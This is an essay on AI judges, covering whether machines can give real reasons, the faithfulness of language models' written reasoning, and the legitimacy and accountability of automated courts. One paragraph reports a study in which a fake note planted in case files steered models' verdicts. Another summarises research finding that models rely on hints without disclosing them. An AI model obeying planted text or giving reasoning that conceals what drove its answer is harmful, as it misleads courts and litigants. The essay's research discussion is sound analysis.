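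*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On the written judgment, GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8, and all three failed. They cited provisions that didn't exist and left out signatures. Developers have since replaced these models, and a missing signature is easy to fix, so the scores are poor evidence about current models.

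Volokh worries more about tampering than about the theoretical objections. One program might decide most of the cases in a state, so someone could gain much more by breaking into it than by bribing a human judge. A litigant might also discover particular words that change its decisions. Publishing the program would let watchdogs test it for bias, but it would also let rich litigants run thousands of versions of their case through it. He tentatively thinks engineers can solve these problems, partly because armies will need solutions too.

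Text planted in a case file can sway a language model's verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested this by hiding a fake registry note in the facts of human rights cases, telling the model to find a violation. The verdicts of five small open models matched the note 73.3% to 96.4% of the time. Some of those matches are coincidence, because about half of the cases in the main sample really were violations, so a correct verdict would have matched the note anyway. Larger models may resist such notes better, but a human judge who found one in a file would probably ask who had put it there.

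### The Martian and the syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) grants that a machine's opinions might one day be indistinguishable from a good judge's. He argues they would still be defective, because a judge must reach the right outcome for the right reason.

His Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, lives in a universe where physics fixes everything. It knows where every particle is, so it can work out exactly what ink marks a human judge would have left on the page. The syntax monster knows every statistical pattern in what people have written and uses those patterns to predict the judge's opinion word for word. Suppose people give these creatures the judges' jobs, and the Martian orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

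Tom asks why. The Martian answers honestly that particles were arranged so that the court's printer would have produced this order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle. The syntax monster can only talk about how often certain characters follow others. Neither answer mentions a debt, a promise or a rule, so neither is even an attempt to justify the order. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs only correlations, but a court order needs a reason.

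This is a very low bar for human judges. Somebody who mechanically applies a bad rule passes, because a rule is at least the sort of thing that can justify a decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that AI fails even so. In his view all of it, present and future, works by finding correlations in data and predicting what people would regard as correct, and better data only makes the predictions more accurate. (He sets aside the thinking machines of science fiction, which he compares to magical creatures.)

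He therefore thinks the written opinion in Volokh's contest is irrelevant. Its reasons could support the decision, but the decision wasn't based on them, and a bystander could have written an equally good justification for a bare verdict. Human judges' reasons often fall short too, but their decisions can still gain support from having been reached through a process based on reasons. This matters most when the law allows several outcomes, because the process is then part of what makes one of them right.

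The argument rules out a lot, including, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts, the automated payment orders that many countries already use, where a judge pastes a program's output into a judgment. That seems a serious drawback when nobody disputes the debt. He exempts traffic lights and breathalysers because the law imposes the requirement and the device is only part of it. But a legislature could require jail for anyone with a bail score of 6, and it isn't clear why the scoring tool wouldn't then be exempt too.

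It is also doubtful whether the argument covers models that reason in words, writing out intermediate steps, often many of them, before they answer. Developers train these models partly by rewarding correct answers, so "predicting what people would say" only partly describes what they learn to do. In the shoplifter's case, a model might write that she was in hospital on the day of her hearing, that her absence was therefore not her fault, and that it is weak evidence she will run away. It would then continue from those sentences to a decision. If removing the hospital stay from the file changed the steps, and the changed steps changed the decision, then the stay would be part of the basis for the decision in a fairly ordinary sense.

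Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that every word still comes from learned correlations. But when someone objects that a judge's brain also runs on physical processes that justify nothing, he replies that justification happens at the higher level of conscious reasoning. He adds that most philosophers think such reasoning doesn't reduce to neurons, whereas an algorithm does reduce to the activity in its circuits.

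His argument relies heavily on that contrast, but he asserts it more than he defends it. If reasons can be real at a higher level in a brain, he needs to explain why they can't be in a machine that reasons in sentences. Consciousness would be the obvious explanation, but he says his argument would hold even for conscious machines. The argument seems sound when applied to the syntax monster, which is defined as having no reasons, and to a simple risk score. For a reasoning model, its soundness depends a good deal on whether the written steps actually determine the answer.

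### Three demands on reasons

People who want reasons from a court may be asking for any of three things:

- **A stated justification**, meaning considerations that would support the decision if they were true. Volokh asks only for this. He says outright that an AI judge need not explain why it reached its result.
- **A true account** of what produced the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's complaint is that a true account of a machine's decision would contain no reasons.
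- **A decision maker who grasps the reasons**, and who sees why illness excuses a missed hearing instead of just reacting to the word "hospital". Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh quotes, argue that following a rule requires a shared social life and an ability to treat the rule as binding. They doubt that an AI without a childhood could have either.

In *State v. Loomis*, the defendant received a justification for his sentence but not a full account of what lay behind it. Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes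 to prison.

The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and his COMPAS risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision. Anyone could read those reasons, but nobody in the courtroom could explain how COMPAS had produced the score. Its developer would not disclose the method, which it called a trade secret, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). A defence expert testified that the court didn't even know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that the secrecy kept him from checking it.

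The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that the trial judge had pointed to independent factors that supported the score, so the score had not determined the result. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Justice Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, added that a court using such tools must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

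That requirement produces a fuller justification, but it doesn't reveal how the score works or whether it swayed the judge. He may well have been right that it made no difference, since he also believed that Loomis had been involved in the shooting, but nobody can repeat the hearing without the score to check. The company chose to keep the formula secret and could have published it. Publishing a neural network would help much less because, as Cox points out, its rules may be too complex for anyone to follow, or may be clear but rest on correlations that make no intuitive sense.

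The three demands come apart in other places too:

| Decision maker | Stated justification | True account | Grasp of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | None | Secret | Presumably yes |
| Published points table for bail | Only a score | Complete | None |
| Judge in *Loomis* | Yes | Missing for the risk score | Yes, except for how the score works |
| Language model | Yes | Uncertain | Disputed |

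### Whether human judges give true accounts

Volokh responds to demands for sincerity by arguing that people rationalise. They often can't tell why they believed a witness. They have a reaction and then look for an explanation that will persuade others. He cites evidence that judges' feelings about the parties influence their rulings in ways the law doesn't allow. The war crimes experiment with federal judges also suggests this.

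Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that if human judges have no real reasons either, the conclusion should be that nobody is fit to judge. But courts have to keep deciding cases. If neither people nor machines decided on real reasons, we would have to choose between them on accuracy and cost, and machines might well win. His better reply is that people can at least tell much better outcomes from much worse ones, so scepticism about human reasoning shouldn't go that far.

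Juries trouble him more, because a jury gives no reasons and its members may have voted the same way on different grounds. He suggests that juries only decide facts, or that it is enough for each juror to have a reason, but he isn't sure either answer works. He concedes that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

Cox argues that when people ask a machine to explain itself, they want an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify the decision are also the reasons that produced it. Such an explanation helps people predict how similar cases will go and challenge a decision that secretly rested on something improper. Many critics prefer human judges because modern AI can't give such explanations. Cox objects that even an ideal human judge, neither biased nor confused, often can't give them either if the judge is uncertain what they ought to do and responds rationally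 to that uncertainty.

In her example, a driverless car is heading for a crowded junction where a van full of law students has broken down. A bystander called Turner hacks the car and makes it turn right, which saves the people in the junction but injures a cyclist called Primo. Primo sues her. Judge Mann considers two theories of what he ought to do and thinks each is 50% likely to be correct. Under one, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a mere means of saving others. Under the other, public necessity is a complete defence and she owes nothing. Each theory implies that the opposite ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake.

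Since the judge has nothing else to go on, it is rational for him to flip a coin. Suppose the coin favours Turner. If the judge writes that public necessity is a complete defence, he has an even chance of being right. If he adds that he flipped a coin because the case was hard, he is certain to be wrong, because both theories imply that the case is not a coin toss. So he should leave the coin out, and his opinion won't be a true account of how he decided.

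Ties like this are rare, but Cox argues that the same problem arises when a judge leans towards one theory or weighs how bad each mistake would be. She concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives no reason to prefer people to machines, at least in hard cases, where explanations seem most important. She doesn't say that the mismatch is harmless in either.

This objection is strong against anyone who demands a complete account, but weaker against Ebrahimi Afrouzi. Judge Mann's opinion is incomplete, but the doctrine it cites was one of the two options he was choosing between, and he would not have flipped a coin between rulings that had nothing in their favour. A true account of his decision would therefore include legal reasons as well as the coin flip, which is enough to meet Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard. A machine whose stated reasons had no connection with its answer would be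 in a worse position than Judge Mann, so it matters how closely a machine's reasons are connected to its answer.

### Evidence on what drives a model's answer

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They often test this by adding something to the question that shouldn't matter, such as a suggestion that a wrong option is correct, and seeing whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews early experiments in which such suggestions changed models' answers but were never mentioned in their stated reasoning. Similarly, a judge might be swayed by sympathy for a defendant but write only about precedent.

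Models that reason at length explain their answers more faithfully than other models, but still not well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which they disclosed using a hint in less than 20% of the cases where they relied on one, along with several other studies that found them more faithful than models without such training. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one comparison found reasoning models substantially more faithful, but it tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. Faithfulness also seems to vary with the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* measures it by planting errors in a model's reasoning to see whether they carry through to the answer, and concludes that the role of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty.

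These tests mostly use general questions. Sadhu and colleagues applied the idea to law, using seven open models. They kept the facts of a case fixed and swapped the legal authority the model had to apply. For example, if prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, a model might have to say whether this violated the right to private life, and then whether it violated the ban on torture. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. But swapping the authority changed the verdict in only 30.0% to 76.7% of the cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

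The gap is less damning than it looks. In half of the sampled cases the correct answer to the original question was no, and the answer to the swapped question would often be no as well, so a perfect judge might also have changed only about half of the verdicts. In another task the swap changed at most 21.7% of answers, but the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent and not the text around it, so a competent lawyer might also have given the same answer. The results of a simpler check are harder to excuse, because none of the stated reasons could have justified them. When the researchers reworded the question in one set of human rights cases without changing its meaning, between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts changed.

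Developers of commercial models can also withhold the models' reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* used a model whose developer charged for a substantial amount of hidden reasoning but never returned it. Users saw a fluent assessment, with no guarantee that the reasons it gave had produced the decision. In *Loomis*, too, a company kept the workings of its system secret. Here, though, disclosure might not be enough if the hidden steps also failed to reflect how the model reached its decision.

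For now, a court shouldn't treat a model's opinion as a true account of why it reached its decision. Machines do have one large advantage over human judges, because repeated tests can expose what a model leaves out of its reasons, just as they can expose a shared bias. Volokh notes that nobody can reliably test a human judge by asking for a decision on the same case twice. With open access to a model, courts could probably learn more about what influences its decisions than anyone will ever know about what influenced the judge who sentenced Loomis.

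It is hard to test whether a model understands reasons. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that eight models' judgements about what is reasonable depended on the same factors as ordinary people's, even where legal doctrine points the other way. The models got the exact numbers wrong. This pattern doesn't show that they understood why those factors matter, because a model that was good at processing language without understanding it would produce the same pattern.

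### The same reasons in both courts

Suppose the human court and the machine court both release the shoplifter and give her the same written justification, that her hospital stay excuses the missed hearing.

The true accounts of the two courts' decisions might differ. Perhaps the machine reacted to the word "hospital", and would also have excused a defendant who skipped court to visit the hospital café. A sensible human judge would not, so the two courts would agree only until such a case came up. If they would agree in every possible case, the machine must respond to illness exactly when the human judge would. People could then predict its decisions as well as the human judge's, and any improper factor that changed its results would have to change the human court's too. So the value of a true account seems to be mostly instrumental.

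If Tom really borrowed the ten shillings, he owes them however the court reached its order, so his chuckle is weak evidence that something else is missing. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is stronger where the law allows several outcomes and only the process can make one of them right. Cox's rational judge may have to flip a coin in such cases, but only between rulings that somebody saw reasons for. A supporter of machines would have to show that a model's written steps play a part similar to seeing those reasons.

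The demand for a decision maker who understands the reasons is the hardest to restate as a demand for better outcomes. Two courts could agree in every possible case even if nobody in one of them had ever understood why illness excuses an absence. This complaint differs from not being heard, because a judge who read only the file could still understand the reasons. It is also hard to say what the shoplifter has lost, since she goes home either way and could never detect the difference. Someone who thinks the state may lock people up only for reasons that some official accepts will say she was wronged, but that is a claim about the court's right to decide her case, and it would hold even if no better decision was possible.

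## Legitimacy and the right to decide

A court can be accurate and fair and still have no right to decide the shoplifter's case. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) explain why in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, using three questions from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who holds a power, how they use it, and what they use it for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency describe how a court works, but legitimacy is about who holds the power. For example, Magistrate Smith may set the woman's bail and a passer-by called Joe may not, even if Joe would do it just as well.

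In Stone and Mittelstadt's main example, a gifted investor has a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky bets. The investor would manage the friend's savings better, but that doesn't entitle the investor to take them over. They conclude that even when power is used perfectly, there are grounds for complaint if the person using it had no right to it.

The example of the friend's savings is less convincing when applied to courts. The friend has the right to decide about the savings because they belong to the friend. A bail decision doesn't belong to the defendant in that way, and somebody else has to make it. The example shows that skill doesn't entitle anyone to take a decision from its owner, but skill may still matter when a state chooses who should make decisions like bail.

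Stone and Mittelstadt also object to researchers who treat legitimacy as a matter of public belief. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. People may be especially likely to misjudge automated systems in this way, because they stop questioning what they use every day, numbers look objective, and companies often keep secret how the systems work.

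Automation can also give power to the people who build the system. When courts adopted COMPAS, its maker gained influence over defendants' liberty, although nobody had authorised the company to set policy on it. A court that used a machine judge would give similar influence to whoever trained the machine.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The best-known argument that algorithms endanger legitimacy comes from John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Danaher was no enemy of transhumanism. He was an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that James Hughes co-founded, according to the institute's notice *Danaher Publishes The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He also isn't worried here about machines seizing power. His concern is the ordinary use of algorithms to organise the information behind public decisions. The argument is short:

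1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. Therefore, reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher supports the first premise by arguing that both results and procedures matter. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and if only procedures mattered, it could reach terrible decisions as long as it treated everyone with respect. He also thinks that respect for people as moral equals rules out coercing them on grounds they cannot examine. Taxpayers who know that a program looks for likely tax evaders must also be able to scrutinise and challenge the factors it uses, though they don't need to follow every line of code.

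To support the second premise, Danaher describes how Amazon stocks some of its warehouses. A person would put books with books, but Amazon's algorithm puts each item wherever there is space and records its location, which saves space and time. Workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them. Danaher fears that public decisions could gradually become like this. Companies and agencies keep algorithms secret, machine-learning programs form rules that even their designers can't interpret, and each program depends on many others. Timcke (2025) raises the same worry about AI agents that act with some independence.

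This premise is only partly true. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* argues that algorithms can increase what it calls transparency of options. In the New York bail simulations, one setting of the program kept crime at the level the judges had achieved while jailing 40.8% fewer Black and 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants. Another kept the jailing rate the same, released every racial group at an equal rate, and cut crime by 23%. A legislature could debate these settings in public, whereas it can't vote on the private trade-offs of 21 Houston magistrates. An algorithm that nobody fully understands can therefore give citizens more say over a system's aims while giving them less insight into individual decisions.

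### Resisting or accommodating it

Danaher considers two responses. One is resistance, which means blocking or dismantling algorithmic systems. He thinks this would often be undesirable, and hard because the technology is everywhere. Understaffed tax agencies can catch more evasion with algorithms, for example, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' prejudices. Danaher points out that programmers can build in their own prejudices, but he thinks any gain in fairness has to be weighed against the loss of understanding.

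Accommodation means keeping the systems while preserving people's ability to take part. Humans could review the machine's decisions, but they can't do much to check a system they don't understand. If the law allowed only systems that somebody could understand, usually only experts would understand them, and the public would have to trust the experts instead.

Danaher had earlier proposed a more transhumanist idea, giving citizens drugs or brain implants to help them remember more and reason better. He now thinks that modest enhancements might close the gap between citizens and experts, but would not help with systems that no human can understand. He gives less credit to "sousveillance", in which citizens record the officials who watch them, because recordings provide data but don't explain how a decision was made.

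Citizens could also have their own AI assistants. This seemed futuristic in 2016, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office. Danaher's doubts still apply. People would depend on whoever built the assistant, and they might learn to defer to it. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often. Merging with the machines might bring real understanding, but he considers that very speculative and isn't sure there would still be individual citizens afterwards. His best hope is to combine human review with enhancement, but he isn't optimistic about it.

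### Replies to Danaher

Chomanski (2022) suggests a weaker first premise, that a lack of understanding and participation makes a decision less legitimate unless the government can justify it. This is more plausible, because few people fully understand any public decision. He also shows that publishing an algorithm may achieve little. He imagines a city that must consult residents before it changes a law. The meeting is open to everyone, but residents can reach it only by helicopter, so hardly anyone can attend. Published code is similarly out of reach for people who can't afford to learn to read it, who are often the people the system makes decisions about.

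But Chomanski then compares algorithms with real judges through stories about Queen Oona, who tries criminal cases. She is biased, and harsher when hungry. A court sage begins to advise her without giving reasons, and auditors find that her verdicts become more accurate. In one continuation, Oona develops an instinct that she can't put into words and becomes more accurate still. In another, she reaches the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski thinks that anyone who accepts the instinct should also accept the deference, since the verdicts are equally accurate and equally unexplained.

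But the stories also differ in that Oona holds the office of judge and the sage doesn't. When Oona follows her instinct, the judge is still deciding, but when she always defers to the sage, she gives her power to someone nobody appointed. Chomanski's good argument that unexplained decisions can be acceptable doesn't settle who may make them.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) accepts that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have obligations in the sense that human rulers do, so the usual standards may apply to them with less force. That seems right about the algorithm itself, but somebody has to put it in charge, and a minister who owes citizens an explanation still owes it after handing the decision to an algorithm.

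### Why knowing best is not enough

Danaher modelled his argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the case for it in three claims: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Estlund attacks the step from knowing to ruling, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that an elite knows them, but his objection doesn't rely on either denial.

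Estlund used the phrase in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought voters' mistakes about economics were a reason to rely less on democracy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked Caplan (Cato Unbound, 2006). In a follow-up, *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he explained that there can be legitimate bosses, but that "because I know best" wouldn't justify the rule of economists, the Pope or his own mother, even if they did know best.

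Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, even though the doctor knows best. Most people have never consented to their government, so it needs some other justification. Estlund thinks this must be one that every reasonable point of view could accept, leaving out views that are crazy or vicious. Even if the Pope knew God's will, an atheist could reasonably doubt it, so the state could not coerce her on that basis. People could also reasonably suspect that an educated elite has biases nobody has noticed yet, whether or not it does.

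Estlund's test allows machine predictions much more easily than machine value judgements. A machine has no class interests to protect, and nearly everyone might come to accept a long, public record of predicting correctly who will return to court. But reasonable people would not all accept that a machine knows how much risk justifies jail. The test also depends on a way of telling reasonable views from unreasonable ones, and critics doubt that a principled way exists.

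Estlund thinks accuracy matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could choose its leaders by flipping a coin, which gives all citizens an equal influence of zero. People reject this because they expect an election to do better than chance. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the jury was wrong, and a vigilante must not punish someone the jury acquitted. The verdict binds them partly because trials tend to find the truth, but within limits it binds them even when a particular jury gets it wrong. Greater accuracy alone isn't enough to justify replacing the jury, because reasonable people must also be able to accept the new method. If they could all accept a more accurate machine, Estlund would seem to have little objection to using it.

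Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, agrees that expertise doesn't entitle someone to command others. In an extract on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he notes that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, has no right to force him to follow her diet. He bases his case on something closer to an anti-authority principle, that incompetent people should not have power over others. This is a good argument against keeping bad magistrates, but it doesn't establish who or what should replace them.

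### Is a machine ruler an autocrat?

Dario Amodei relied on an idea like Estlund's in a November 2026 post published by NDTV Profit, where he wrote that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. He said that for thousands of years, defenders of autocracy have promised better, faster or more decisive government. He doubts the promise, but argues that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for better government.

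Part of the traditional case against autocracy applies less neatly to machines. People have feared autocrats because they enrich themselves and jail their critics, and a well-designed machine might not do either. Its controllers might, though, and Amodei's post also condemns AI companies that would seize power, including any that would then hand it to an AI. His point about self-determination applies better. The subjects of a perfectly kind and wise king don't govern themselves, and the same is true if the king is a computer.

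The comparison fits a world-ruling singleton much better than a bail court. Many democracies appoint judges for long terms so that voters can't tell them how to decide. Those judges aren't autocrats, because they apply laws that elected politicians wrote and can change. A machine judge could work under the same laws. Amodei's argument would then give no special reason to object to it, unless the machine made the value judgements that the law had left open.

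### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the other side its best account of why anyone should obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that authority can be a service to the people under it. *The Service Conception* explains two of his conditions. Under the "normal justification thesis", a person must act better on the reasons she already has if she tries to follow the authority's commands than if she doesn't. Under the "independence condition", acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse would presumably fail this condition.

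Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives an example that makes the idea attractive. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack. A doctor on board can't perform the treatment himself, but he can tell another passenger what to do. She already has a duty to help if she can, and the best way to help is to follow his orders, so she ought to do what he says because he says it. His knowledge seems to give him authority over her for those few minutes, even though she never voted for him or agreed to obey him.

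Raz's conditions don't require the authority to be human. If the instructions came from a program in the plane's first-aid kit, her duty would be the same. Tax software could also have a little of this authority over someone who wants to pay what she owes but would get the sum wrong by herself.

Viehoff doubts that expertise can justify political authority in this way, because people must be able to identify the expert. Suppose a citizen gets 70% of moral questions about the law right by herself. A true expert would get 90% right and a convincing fraud 50%. If the chance that she picks the true expert is $q$, deference helps her only when

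$$0.9q + 0.5(1-q) > 0.7$$

which means that $q$ must be above 0.5. With a shoemaker this is easy, since people who can't make shoes can still feel whether a pair fits. But to check a moral expert's record, the citizen has only her own moral views, and those are what the expert was supposed to correct. Citizens with different views will therefore choose different experts, whereas a state needs nearly everyone to obey the same one. A machine has this problem with value judgements but much less with predictions, because anyone can count how many defendants came back to court.

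Other critics think Raz's account permits too much. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz objects that it can't deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. Hershovitz's own *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture when democratic authority is legitimate. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* argues that the morality of a procedure must count to some extent apart from its results, partly because many people think the state has to justify coercion to every individual. A follower of Raz could reply that making laws is one of the things people should do for themselves, so the dictator fails the independence condition. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who gives it accepts that deciding has value beyond getting the right result.

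Raz's theory also doesn't fully fit the bail hearing. An order to return to court on a certain date may help the shoplifter do what she ought to do anyway, but locking her up doesn't direct her to do anything. Estlund separates authority, the power to create duties, from legitimacy, which for him is about whether the state may issue and enforce its commands. Even if Raz's theory showed that people should follow a machine's orders, someone would still have to show that the state may lock them up based on a machine's decision.

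### The case for judging by results alone

Richard Arneson, an American political philosopher, holds that procedures matter only for their results. In *Debate: Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a short summary of his later article, adds that people differ greatly in political skill and in how much they care about justice, so giving everyone a say is justified only by its effects, such as stopping corrupt elites from abusing their power.

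Arneson's view gives supporters of replacement a strong reply to Estlund. A county's magistrates might jail 100 people a year whom a machine would rightly have released. Anyone who defends the magistrates' right to decide would have to explain to those people why that right justifies their time in jail, which would be hard to do face to face.

Danaher's example of the cruelly treated witness is a weaker objection to the instrumentalist view than it seems, because the witness's suffering is also a result, as Danaher notes. A bigger problem is that legitimacy would become unstable. If a court is legitimate only while no feasible alternative does better, it could lose its right to decide as soon as a slightly better program came out. People need to know which decisions bind them without first reading the latest comparison. An instrumentalist can correctly answer that constant switching would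 itself have bad results, but taking those results into account makes the standard very hard to apply.

This standard would also be hard for machines to meet. "Over time" covers tampering, misuse by a future government and the slow loss of human skill, and a simulation of New York bail cases tests none of these. Even someone who cares only about results would need far more evidence than anyone has today before giving machines the final word.

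### Taxes, lotteries and central banks

Governments already make many decisions without deliberation by the people affected, and most people don't regard them all as illegitimate. When tax software multiplies an income by a rate that parliament chose, for example, taxpayers can check the result by hand. Choosing whom to audit is different, since tax agencies may hide their criteria to stop people from gaming them. But an audit only starts an inquiry, and the taxpayer can still dispute what she owes. This suggests that Danaher's first premise should require people to understand the grounds of the final decision, but not every step that led to it.

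Lotteries offer even less room for argument. In 1969 the United States drew birthdays from a glass jar to decide which young men it would call up first for the Vietnam War. Nobody could argue for a different place in the order, and there was no reason why one birthday came out before another. Many people thought the war was wrong, but a lottery is easy to understand and can be a fair way to share a burden among people with equal claims to avoid it. Deciding bail by lottery would be outrageous, because defendants differ in ways that matter. An individual result can therefore be acceptable without a reason behind it, but only when there are no relevant differences between the people affected.

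Central banks are the best precedent for supporters of machine decisions. A small committee of experts sets interest rates, which affect almost everyone's mortgage or job, using models that few citizens could follow. Elected politicians usually set the goal, such as low inflation, and can change the law. Viehoff describes a similar case, in which citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease and can best do so by obeying the government's chief scientist. The scientist's orders may then bind them, but Viehoff doesn't regard this as a core case of political authority, because the scientist didn't choose the aim.

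A machine that predicted missed court dates under a threshold set by parliament would be in roughly the scientist's position, while one that set its own threshold would not. The comparison isn't perfect, since central bankers also make value judgements, such as how much unemployment to risk to bring down inflation. Danaher would add that deference to experts is a compromise people put up with and should get rid of if they can. That is fair, but existing institutions then fail his standard too, and the question becomes whether machines would make things worse.

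### A parliament that votes for a machine judge

Stone and Mittelstadt think that democratic authorisation is the most promising way to make automated decisions legitimate. For example, a party might promise to hand bail decisions to a machine, win a free election and pass the law. Individual consent rarely works, because a defendant can't take her case to a different court and may not understand the system well enough to agree to it. They also consider "public reason", the idea that power needs a justification no reasonable citizen would reject. It may settle the basics of a constitution, but reasonable citizens will keep disagreeing about how many harmless people a court may jail to prevent one crime. A vote can settle that question despite the disagreement, because it gives everyone equal influence.

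Members of parliament would not have to understand the code. Stone and Mittelstadt compare automated systems to insurance, where legislatures and regulators decide who may sell policies and under what rules, but don't set each customer's premium. They admit that money and education give some citizens more influence than others, so real votes confer legitimacy only to a degree. The same is true of the laws that appoint human magistrates. If one parliament had set up both courts in the equal-outcomes case, the shoplifter could not say that only the human court had democratic backing. She could still object, as Danaher does, that voting for a machine didn't help her understand its decisions.

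A vote might also fail to make the machine independent of the government. Governments are often parties to court cases, including every prosecution, so judges must be independent of them. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* warns that advanced AI could threaten this independence and that it remains unclear how to protect it. A government with access to a shared machine might be able to change the outcome of a trial with one software update the night before. A parliament can legitimately write the rules for bail, but it has no right to decide who wins a particular case, so it can't give that right to a machine's operators.

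### Whether people must be able to change their minds

No criminal court could work if its authority depended on each person's continuing consent, because anyone arrested could withdraw it. Estlund rejects John Locke's suggestion that people consent to the state just by enjoying its benefits, because nobody can consent without realising it. He proposes instead that refusing consent sometimes has no effect. If it would be wrong to refuse to accept a decent jury system, people are under its authority whether they accept it or not. Supporters of replacing judges with algorithms could make the same argument for an excellent machine court, but they would have to show that refusing it would be wrong, and people who reasonably doubted the machine's values would have a good objection.

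It is much more plausible that a whole society must be able to change its mind. A law that no later parliament could repeal would give today's voters power over people too young to vote or not yet born. Constitutions do this to some extent, but most allow amendments. Someone who cares only about results should also want to be able to reverse a decision to use a machine, because one that works well this year may work badly after an update or when patterns of crime change.

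A legal power of repeal may not be enough to return decisions to humans. Danaher notes that it may be very difficult to insist on systems people can understand after opaque ones have taken over a field. If machines had decided every bail case for 30 years and parliament then voted to bring back human magistrates, there might be nobody still working who had ever decided one. To keep the choice open, the state would have to keep training human magistrates and giving them real cases, even if the machine would have decided some of those cases better.

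## Accountability for wrong decisions

A parliament can bring back human magistrates for future cases, but that doesn't help a defendant already jailed because of a machine's error. Suppose the shoplifter spends three weeks in jail and loses her job because a bail program relied on a file that contained another woman's missed hearing. She could reasonably want an explanation, her release, a corrected file, money for her lost wages, and a penalty for whoever was careless. The same party can't always provide all of these.

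| | The machine | Its maker | The court or agency using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering for the decision | Can produce an explanation, true or not | Can explain the design, if it is willing to disclose it | Can explain why it uses the system and defend the result |
| Correcting it | Can rerun the case if someone orders that | Can repair the fault | Can reverse the decision |
| Compensating for it | Has nothing to pay with | Can pay if a law or contract requires it | Can pay, usually out of taxes |
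| Punishment for it | Loses nothing it cares about, as far as anyone knows | Can lose money or the contract, and its staff can face charges | Its officials can lose their jobs or face charges |

The machine does badly on all four, but some of these failures matter less than others. The program doesn't need to be the one that pays the shoplifter's wages. If punishment is meant to prevent the next mistake, an engineer who fixes the program may achieve more than a fine would. But fixing a program isn't a way of blaming anyone, so people who think punishment is partly about giving wrongdoers what they deserve will still want a person to blame.

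Answering for a decision is harder to delegate than making it. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, separates liability from responsibility. Judges and arbitrators rarely have to pay damages for their decisions, but by signing one they undertake to answer professionally for the reasoning and the result. Meliniotis regards any responsibility that we assign to a developer or an institution for a machine's output as a legal fiction. That seems too strong. A hospital can answer for buying a faulty scanner, even though nobody there produced the misleading image, and a court could similarly answer for choosing a bail program. But in both cases the institution answers only for its choice of tool. Nobody could take responsibility for jailing the shoplifter and explain why they did it.

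### The responsibility gap

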